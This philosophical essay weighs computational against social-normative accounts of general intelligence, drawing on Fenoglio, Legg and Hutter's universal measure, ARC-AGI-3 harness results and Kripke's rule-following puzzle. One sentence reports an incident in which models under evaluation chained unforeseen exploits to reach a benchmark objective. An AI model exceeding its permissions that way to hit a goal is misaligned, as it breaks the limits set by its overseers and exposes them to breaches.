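# General intelligence as computation or as a social and normative achievement

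## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is the ability to understand and act well across an open-ended range of tasks and situations. Researchers disagree about what this ability consists in. According to the computational view, a system has it because of the computation or learning process the system carries out, whatever its social position. According to the social-normative view, it consists at least partly in taking part in shared practices that have standards of correctness, such as making claims and defending them when someone objects.

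Suppose a hospital uses a system that solves nearly every problem people set for it. It reads scans, drafts contracts with suppliers and recommends drug doses, all better than most specialists. Then it recommends a dose that harms a patient. The doctor who accepted the dose will have to account for it, as will the hospital and perhaps the company that built the system, but the system will not. It can produce an explanation, even an apology, but it has no licence to lose and no obligations to anyone. Does the system have general intelligence, or does it lack part of what general intelligence requires?

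Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that greater ability would not give language models what they lack. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text, usually with further training to converse, reason or act. When a person and a language model exchange messages, only the person judges whether the output is correct, only people answer for the consequences, and the output does not count as a claim until somebody takes it up. On this account, the dose was wrong, but the mistake was not the system's own, because it had made no commitment. Fenoglio applies the point to a security incident of July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which models under evaluation chained together unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark objective. People had set the objective and the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach. *Generative KI für TA* (2025),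 a German text on generative AI, draws a similar contrast between human speakers, who take responsibility for what they say, and generative models, which have only a functional perspective.

A defender of the computational view can accept all of these observations but deny that they concern intelligence, since who answers for a wrong dose is a matter of law and custom. Suppose two copies of the same program run in different countries, and only in one can people challenge the program, demand reasons from it and strike it off a professional register. Both copies run the same computations, so on the computational view either both have general intelligence or neither does. On Fenoglio's account the difference between the countries could matter, because his criterion is "not behavioral but positional", meaning that it concerns a speaker's place in a practice of mutual assessment.

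Whether the hospital's system is generally intelligent is a separate question from whether it feels anything or deserves moral regard. For this reason, an essay in Aeon on human uniqueness distinguishes between intelligence, consciousness and personhood. It also distinguishes sentience, the capacity to feel, from sapience, the capacity to use concepts and understand claims.

### Computation, learning and function

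An algorithm is an explicit, step-by-step procedure for solving a problem that a person can follow without ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* gives the school methods of addition and multiplication as examples. Computation, in the plainest sense, is carrying out such a procedure. It doesn't depend on a particular material, so a pocket calculator and a pupil with a pencil can both add 48 to 75. The computational theory of mind is the view that the mind is literally a computing system. On this view, the same abstract description could be true of neurons, silicon chips or an arrangement of pulleys and levers.

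Learning is change in a system's behaviour as a result of what it has encountered. Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for recognising junk mail, but a neural network can arrive at usable rules if engineers train it on enough examples. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward or doesn't, and shifts its policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) towards whatever brought reward. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, note that some methods of this kind reproduce the patterns people show when they practise a motor skill. Such feedback corrects errors in one sense, but the two sides disagree about, among other things, whether it amounts to holding the system to a standard.

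Much of the philosophical support for the computational view comes from functionalism, the view that what kind of mental state something is depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop, and wincing or moaning. The activity of certain nerve fibres may play that role in human beings. If something else played it in a silicon-based Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. Functionalism is about what mental states are and computationalism is about what mental processes are, so a philosopher can hold either without the other.

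Functionalism, which defines mental states by their roles, does not by itself decide between the two views of general intelligence. The usual version defines a role only by causal relations among stimulation, behaviour and the system's other states, so it leaves out the system's relations to other people. But some roles depend on other people and on rules, as a goalkeeper's depends on a team and the rules of a game. A philosopher who thinks understanding is more like this kind of role can still define it by its role and hold the social-normative view.

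### Regularities and norms

A norm is a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect, whereas a regularity is only what people mostly do. A speed limit is still a norm even if most drivers break it. If most people in an office take the lift, a colleague who takes the stairs is doing something unusual but not incorrect.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, propose three signs that a regularity in language has become a norm. People correct departures from it as errors; they expect others to conform and believe that others expect the same of them; and somebody writes it into a style guide or a marking scheme. In their hypothetical example, teachers at a school begin to use a language model's phrases in their comments on pupils' work. At first the phrases are merely frequent. Later the teachers copy them into the marking scheme, and a pupil who words the point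 differently may lose marks. The phrases and the model have stayed the same, but people now treat those who depart from the phrases differently. Liapis and Panagopoulos deny that the model brings any authority of its own to this change.

Marking is a practice, a routine of doings and sayings held together by shared understandings, rules and purposes. Some practices have rules that create the acts they regulate. Kicking a ball into a net, for example, scores a goal only where the rules of football are in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) uses scoring a goal to explain such "constitutive" rules, and reports that the philosopher John Searle explains money and assertion in the same way. A discursive practice is one in which some performances count as claims, for which people can ask and give reasons. Examples include a trial and an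 argument over a bus timetable. Defenders of the social-normative view think claims depend on a practice much as goals do, so the same sounds could be an assertion in one setting and not in another.

Norms of this sort differ from advice about reaching a goal. "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" does not apply to someone who is content with a cold hut. A chess program that loses has missed its goal, even if every move was correct under the rules. The social-normative view concerns failures of correctness, and a record of how often a system reaches its goals does not settle whether it can fail in that way.

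### Four claims about social intelligence

People who say that intelligence is social may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The origin claim is that general intelligence arises only through learning from and with others. Richardson and colleagues come close to it when they argue that much of a skilled thinker's competence is tacit and grows through practice within a community. The constitution claim is that participating in a social practice is part of what general intelligence is. Richardson and colleagues also hold a version of this claim. They take intelligence to be an activity of trying, failing and revising, and one of the seven features they give it is being answerable to other people who argue back and challenge how one has framed a problem. Fenoglio goes further and treats understanding as a status within a practice. On this view, looking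 for understanding inside a machine is a mistake about what kind of thing understanding is.

The bearer claim is that a group, not an individual, has general intelligence. Insects provide a modest model. A honeybee swarm looking for a nest site sends out scouts, which dance to recruit others and send signals that stop recruitment to rival sites. The swarm commits to one site only as evidence accumulates. Ant colonies solve routing problems although no single ant represents the solution. Neither has anything like general intelligence, but both show how a group can be the solver. Liapis and Panagopoulos also look beyond the individual, to a system of people, models and institutions, but they want to explain how meanings become stable, not who is intelligent.

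The attribution claim is that calling something generally intelligent gives it a status as well as reporting a fact about it. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence, like health, is a "thick" concept, part description and part evaluation. They find the evaluation in the competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other kinds. Another prominent definition leaves out physical tasks, and so ranks mental work above manual. This is good evidence that values enter into the choice of a definition, but once people have chosen one, there may still be a fact about which machines meet it.

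A person can accept one of the four claims and reject the rest. Suppose a woman learns everything she knows from parents, teachers and colleagues, then spends the rest of her life alone on an island. Someone who accepts only the origin claim will say that she needed other people to become intelligent but does not need them to stay intelligent, that the intelligence is hers and not a group's, and that it is a plain fact that she has it. Now suppose engineers build an adult being that already has all the knowledge it will ever have, and on its first day the people of a village start to argue with it and exchange promises with it. The being has learned nothing from anyone, but it participates in the village's practices, which is what the constitution claim requires. It participates as an individual, just as one person holds the office of judge, and an observer could be wrong about whether it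 participates. Someone could therefore accept the constitution claim alone.

The bearer claim alone could be true of a swarm that has a human engineer's range of abilities and whose members exchange signals but never hold one another to a standard. The swarm would have general intelligence because of what the signals jointly compute, even if it had formed yesterday and nobody had noticed it. A psychologist might accept only the attribution claim. She thinks "intelligent" is partly a word of praise that people apply to capacities they value, but she sees no reason why those capacities could not develop and remain in a single isolated brain.

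Only one of the four claims, the constitution claim, contradicts the computational view outright. A computationalist can agree that no child becomes intelligent alone, since children may acquire the right computation through the company of others. The imaginary swarm also fits the computational view, because it is itself a computing system. The attribution claim is compatible in a mild form, in which people decide which capacities to call intelligence and the computation determines who has them. It conflicts with the computational view only if it holds that being intelligent is nothing more than being called intelligent. If children who grew up without company never learned to reason, that would support the origin claim but barely affect the case for the constitution claim.

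### The main argument for the constitution claim

The best-known route to the constitution claim starts from meaning. Fenoglio assembles most of it from Ludwig Wittgenstein, from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, and from Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the commitments that speakers undertake. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To mean something is to be answerable to a standard that one's dispositions do not fix.
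2. Having concepts, and so having human-level general intelligence, consists in being answerable to such standards.
3. Only a community's practice of assessment can create such standards.
4. So only a participant in such a practice has general intelligence.

A disposition is what a person would in fact do. A child may be disposed to call navy-blue coats black, although her word "black" is not true of them. If her dispositions settled what she meant, she could never misapply the word. In 1982 Kripke required that whatever fixes a word's meaning also fix how the speaker ought to apply it, and he argued that dispositions do not. His opponents agree that "green", if it means green, applies correctly only to green things, but they deny that any obligation follows. For them, "correct" only distinguishes true uses from false ones, and a speaker who calls a red thing green says something false but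 violates no duty of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity, there is little consensus on this dispute, so the argument begins from a contested premise.

Step 2 extends the argument from words to minds. In machine learning, as the essay in Aeon observes, intelligence is simply the capacity to solve problems. For human-level intelligence, at least, Step 2 also requires the solver to have concepts, in a sense that involves being answerable. A critic could accept everything in the argument about meaning and still reply that the hospital's system, given what it can do, doesn't need meaning in so demanding a sense.

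The third step depends on whether norms hold because words have meanings or words have meanings because norms are in force. If meaning comes first, and comes from inside one person's head or from causal links between that head and the world, then the standards come with the meaning and no community is necessary. The same entry interprets Kripke's demand as concerning only the obligations that follow from meaning, so a reader can accept the demand and still reject the premise about communities.

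The argument also has a gap just before its conclusion, where it moves from communal standards to participation. A dog at a show is subject to a standard that a community created, but it takes no part in the judging. Fenoglio describes language models similarly, with people assessing their outputs and the models assessing nothing. To close the gap, a defender has to add that being answerable, in the sense that matters for having concepts, is reciprocal. Fenoglio does add this. He holds that undertaking a commitment means standing in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where the speaker bears the consequences of losing entitlement to a claim. This further premise is reasonable, but it needs its own defence.

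None of the four steps implies that nobody could program a machine to participate. The conclusion that only participants have general intelligence leaves open what sorts of thing can participate, just as a rule that only members may vote leaves open who can join. A writer can treat mutual accountability as central to the mind and still expect machines to share in it. The essay in Aeon takes from Kant the idea that free action rests on reasons that others can assess, and from Hegel the idea that people must build frameworks for holding one another accountable. It ends by recommending that people build artificial persons and treat them as equals. Fenoglio is more guarded. He denies that a machine could acquire standing merely by becoming more capable, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give it a place in the practice. On his view, a better program would not make the hospital's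 system answerable for its doses, though different institutions conceivably might.

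## General intelligence as computation and learning

Supporters of the computational view have proposed several accounts of general intelligence. Some concern the process inside the machine, while others concern only how well it performs or how quickly it learns. None requires that anyone be able to hold the machine answerable for what it does.

### Conversation, symbols and reward

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, and in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he proposed a game to replace it. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Peter Wolfendale, the philosopher who wrote the Aeon essay, thinks tests of this kind erase the difference between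 appearing to have a mind and having one. Turing's proposal was more modest, because he offered the game as a clearer question and not as a definition of thinking. Brandom later took an interest in the game because it puts the machine into a conversation, but to do well the machine only has to be hard to tell from a person. Turing also suggested building a machine with something like a child's mind and educating it, so he didn't reject the idea that intelligence might need teachers.

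In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a physical symbol system, a machine that stores patterns standing for things, combines them into larger expressions, and has procedures for creating, changing and erasing those expressions. A simple example is a program that stores "water boils at 100°C" and uses it to work out how to boil an egg. Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has everything general intelligence needs, and that anything with general intelligence is a physical symbol system.

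Programs of this sort did well where somebody could write the rules down. But Wolfendale points out that an algorithm that makes coffee with a robot arm in a laboratory breaks down in an ordinary kitchen, where too many things might matter for anyone to list. Neural networks later learned many skills that no one had managed to codify. Their success is evidence against the claim that intelligence requires symbols, unless trained networks turn out to contain symbols under some other description. It is consistent with the computational view, since neural networks also compute.

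*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver and colleagues, argues that a single objective, collecting as much reward as possible, could in a rich enough environment give rise to perception, memory, language and the other abilities people associate with intelligence. In one of its examples, a squirrel whose reward is having enough to eat has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. On this account, social intelligence needs no separate explanation, because other agents are part of the environment and an agent that can anticipate and influence them will collect more reward.

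Social skills clearly help animals get what they need, but it is harder to show that a learner driven only by reward would acquire them in a realistic amount of time. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience it would take. A learner may also follow a convention only because breaking it reduces its reward. Their account leaves open whether the learner would treat a breach as incorrect, which a defender of the social-normative view will want to know.

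### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of intelligence as success across many environments into a formula. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples the agent feels cold, warm or hot and receives a reward of 0, 1 or 0.3 respectively. The agent's intelligence is

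$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, defined as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in light of everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
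- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's overall score.

The sum runs over infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler environments more weight, halving it for each additional bit of complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense because a short program can print it, while a long random string is complex because usually no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it.

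Legg and Hutter justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next, which an intelligence test would mark wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to gain, on average, from preferring simple explanations, even though this sometimes leads to disaster. In another of their examples, a man repeatedly offers you a $10 note, which you get by saying yes. When he offers the thirteenth, you have every reason to say yes again, but this time he will shoot you if you do. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice given what you know. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to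 Occam's razor.

A toy case illustrates the effect of the weights. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Two are puzzles that the agent solves alone. The third is a game in which the agent earns reward only if it learns the conventions its partners already follow.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Solitary agent's reward | Sociable agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
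| Puzzle A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Puzzle B | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Game of conventions | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |
| Overall score | | | 0.156 | 0.145 |

The solitary agent fails completely at the game of conventions but still gets the higher score, because social skill counts here as one lightly weighted task among others. Mastering the game adds only 0.004 to an agent's score, while the sociable agent's slightly weaker performance on the puzzles lowers its score by about 0.016.

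These complexities are invented, and the real measure includes infinitely many social environments, not one. In *From AGI to ASI*, co-written with Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress that the measure covers every cooperative task a computer could describe. They conclude that pursuing a high score need not, in principle, lead to a superintelligence that ignores everyone else. But the measure can include social environments and still give them very little weight. A program that describes partners with their own language and customs will usually be longer than one that describes a puzzle, unless some short program can also generate the partners.

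The ranking also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest program has to run. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines can add at most a fixed number of bits to any description, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. They expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, but in the toy case three bits are enough to reverse the result. If another machine shortens the description of the game of conventions from 8 bits to 5 and leaves the puzzles unchanged, the sociable agent scores 0.172 and the solitary agent still scores 0.156. At 6 bits they tie. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

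AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones more credence, updates on its observations and plans accordingly. No real computer could run it. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a program can approximate the true score increasingly well but cannot compute it, which makes a practical test hard to build.

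AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible in the original theory, considers only computable environments. Because AIXI is not itself computable, it cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI, and so cannot accurately model an agent as intelligent as itself. That looks like a serious omission if intelligence consists partly in dealing with other reasoners. But Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and can allow for other universal agents. The omission therefore seems to have come from the original mathematics and not from the computational view as such.

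Legg and Hutter define intelligence without specifying how the agent chooses its actions. A person pressing keys would count as an agent, and two agents with the same pattern of responses would get the same score even if they worked differently inside. Unlike Newell and Simon, Legg and Hutter don't say that a particular kind of processing makes a system intelligent. Their measure supports the computational view in a narrower way, by defining intelligence in general terms without reference to the agent's standing among other people.

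### Learning efficiency and a list of abilities

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can get a system to perform well at almost any one task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the quicker learner shows more intelligence, unless she already knew a similar game.

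ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded, defines AGI along these lines, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzles draw only on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object or simple counting, so that nobody gains an advantage from language or schooling. This makes the comparison between people and machines fairer, but it also means that the designers try to exclude what people learn from their culture. A defender of the constitution claim could object that they are excluding part of the intelligence they want to measure.

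In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential classification of human cognitive abilities, to choose ten areas worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, but neither scored any points for storing long-term memories.

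In this definition, other people are mainly something to reason about. The area for reasoning includes "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, but none of the ten areas covers taking part in an argument or being answerable for a claim. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that people do these things by using the listed abilities. On the social-normative view, at least some of those abilities, such as reasoning with concepts, already depend on taking part in arguments and being answerable for claims, so adding these activities to the list would not settle the disagreement.

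### Where results stand

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the test in March, people could solve all the games and frontier AI scored 0.26%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

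The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra had to rely on notes it selected to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, it could also keep its private reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

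| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving Astra's reasoning affected its score far more than increasing its reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

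An earlier experiment suggests why. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the official harness affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra show a gap in the same direction.

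So the measured ability belongs to a model together with its memory, since neither the model's parameters nor the games changed between the two harnesses. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter may be fairer for comparing machines with people, because people remember their plans between moves. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it knows less about how the model reaches its answers.

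All of this is compatible with the computational view, since a model with a memory is still a computing system, but it makes it harder to say which system is intelligent. In a separate setup, Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. If the tools count as part of the system, the people and institutions around it might count too. A computationalist could accept this, along with the bearer claim, but the adapter gave the model memory without making it a participant in anyone's practice of giving reasons.

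Astra has caught up with people on ARC Prize's measure of efficiency. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as effectively human parity on the benchmark. But ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Players must discover each game's goal but cannot question it or persuade anyone to change it.

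Newer models had overtaken Astra on other tests by November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points. The order varies by task, however. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a programming benchmark, compared with 65.5% for Astra, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat both on a test of business tasks. Fable 5.2 also scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for Astra. These results make it difficult to dismiss current systems as narrow, but none of the tests was designed to measure whether a system can hold itself or others to a standard.

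### Who frames the problem?

Wolfendale's main target is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s, imagined a learner that receives a stream of ones and zeros and has to predict what comes next. The learner considers every program that could produce such a stream, rules out those whose output doesn't match what it has seen, and gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify in advance the ones that will run forever without producing a result, so nobody can carry out the procedure in full. Its supporters reply that it is an ideal that real intelligence approximates.

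Wolfendale does not think this reply goes far enough. His deeper complaint is that the ideal leaves out the work of turning a confusing situation into a definite problem, which is much of the difficulty in science. Each hypothesis is an entire program with an endless output, and nothing in the method divides that output into predictions about water, proteins or planets. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins only after scientists had decided how to represent amino acid sequences and structures. In other cases, such as composing jazz, it may not even be clear what would count as success. Universal learning algorithms avoid this difficulty by turning every problem into the same one, to which they can apply brute force.

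A defender of universal induction can answer that framing is part of the calculation. If thinking in terms of proteins helps predict the data, some of the short programs that fit the data may contain parts that work like the concept of a protein, without anyone having put them there. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the ideal has no room for concepts. But appealing to unlimited search doesn't explain how a learner with limited time would find such a program, or how it would recognise the useful parts and apply them to a new question. Wolfendale is most persuasive about this practical problem.

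His argument has less force against actual AI systems, which don't work by universal induction. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of universal induction, but they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a modest case of framing. Nobody told the model what mattered in each game. It invented a compact notation for objects, controls and plans, and recorded, for example, which position on the screen made something rotate. But ARC Prize had chosen the grid, the available actions and the goal. Astra worked out how to describe the problem it was given, which falls short of deciding that a different problem is more worth solving.

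Even if the objection succeeds, it does not establish the social-normative view. A solitary inventor might reframe a problem repeatedly, and Wolfendale himself expects machines to become capable of reframing. A defender of the constitution claim would still have to show that judging one framing better than another requires standards that only a community can supply.

### Are definitions of AGI ever neutral?

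According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, every definition of AGI depends on assumptions about what is valuable or worth doing. The range of proposed tests gives this some support. One requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, and another requires it to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system might pass either test and fail the other, and nobody can decide which matters more by studying the system. Studying a system also can't show whether Hendrycks and colleagues chose the right ten areas or were right to weight them equally. Someone who cared mostly about scientific discovery might give reasoning far more than 10%.

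One reply is that researchers could adopt a common measure just to compare systems, without supposing that it captures what intelligence really is. Some psychologists likewise use *g*, the general factor that statisticians extract from people's scores on different mental tests, only as shorthand for the fact that the scores tend to rise and fall together. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find a similar ambition in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues, who wanted a common language for measuring progress. But Morris and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out physical tasks, which are no harder to measure than mental ones. They also wanted tests to reflect things people value besides money, even where those are difficult to quantify. This is a fair criticism of their proposal, but it doesn't show that a more neutral one is impossible.

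Legg and Hutter's measure is perhaps the best candidate for a measure of general intelligence that doesn't depend on human priorities. It covers every computable environment and every computable way of assigning reward, including countless ones that nobody would want a machine to master. This breadth is also a weakness, because average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters for building useful systems in this one, a criticism that Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. They mention limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. But someone would then have to decide which tasks those are, and a strict limit would also invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. It is hard to see how researchers could keep human priorities out of the choice of tasks and still make the score track what people care about.

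The choice between these accounts of general intelligence can determine whether a given machine qualifies. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI that can match the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. The newsletter acknowledges that this definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and that most jobs involve more than using a computer. A reader who thinks general intelligence requires the ability to deal with other people could accept its account of everything Fable 5.2 did and still deny that the model is close to general intelligence.

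## What separates following a rule from fitting a pattern

The main argument for the constitution claim starts from the premise that to mean something is to be answerable to a standard that one's dispositions do not determine. Most of the support for this premise comes from Wittgenstein's puzzle about continuing a series of numbers (*Philosophical Investigations*, 1953, sections 185 to 242).

Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 8 on the board and asks what comes next. One pupil has been doubling and says 16. Another has been adding 2 and 4 by turns and says 10. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) uses this series to explain the puzzle about rule-following and adds a formula, $f(n) = 1165n^3 - 6989n^2 + 12814n - 6988$, which produces 2, 4, 8 and then 7004. All three answers fit the numbers on the board, so if only one is correct, something other than those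 numbers must make it correct.

The teacher cannot settle the matter by stating the rule "Double each number", because a pupil could take this to mean doubling as far as 8 and adding 2 after that. If she explains what she means by "double", the pupil can misunderstand that explanation too, and any further one. Wittgenstein argues in section 201 that if any action accords with a rule on some interpretation, it also conflicts with the rule on another, and then there is no such thing as accord or conflict. He concluded that following a rule doesn't always mean interpreting it, not that nobody follows rules. People learn to continue a series through examples, practice and correction, and eventually they just write down the next number.

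### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke turned the puzzle into a challenge about meaning. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

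The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125 but disputes that your word "plus" stood for addition. He grants you a perfect memory and claims that there was nothing definite to remember. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he is therefore not asking how you know what you meant. Kripke thinks the sceptic's claim is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. That fact must single out addition from all its rivals and show why 125 is the answer you ought to give.

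Your past use of "plus" cannot settle whether you meant addition or quus, because the sceptic designed quus to agree with every sum you have done. An inner formula has the same problem. Suppose you learned to add two numbers by making two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by combining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. This is Wittgenstein's regress again, because you need another rule to interpret the first.

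Legg and Hutter used simplicity to prefer 10 over 58 as the continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, and addition is surely simpler than quaddition. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is such a fact. People also don't find out what they mean by looking for the simplest theory of their own past behaviour. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports a further worry that any human measure of simplicity would itself need interpreting.

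David Lewis responded to this last worry by arguing that some distinctions belong to reality itself, whatever humans find simple, and that our words refer to the most natural candidates that fit our use of them. On his view, adding continues in the same way as the numbers get bigger, whereas quadding involves a switch. Burgess, who finds the idea not credible, compares it to tapping a crystal, which splits along a plane that was already there, however weak the tap. Paul Boghossian objects that the sense in which green is a natural property may have nothing to do with how addition is a natural function. But if Lewis is right, there is a standard that goes beyond a speaker's use of a word, and no community had to create it.

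### Dispositions under ideal conditions

Kripke has three objections to the idea that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer 125 and to give the sum in many other untested cases. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so reliably answers 28 to 19 plus 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is computing some odd function correctly. Third, what a person means bears on what she should say, while her dispositions concern only what she will say.

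The best reply is to consider what speakers would do under better conditions. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. He suggests that, similarly, the right answer for enormous numbers is the one a speaker would reach by repeating the procedure she already uses. This has some appeal because the procedure is made of small steps. Adding one column involves two digits and perhaps a carried 1, which makes 200 cases, and a person could easily show what she would do in each.

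Boghossian answers that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, whereas a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she therefore has the potential to be world champion. Kripke adds that we have no idea what such a person would say. She might go mad and give quus-like answers. We could stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, but that would assume what we wanted to explain.

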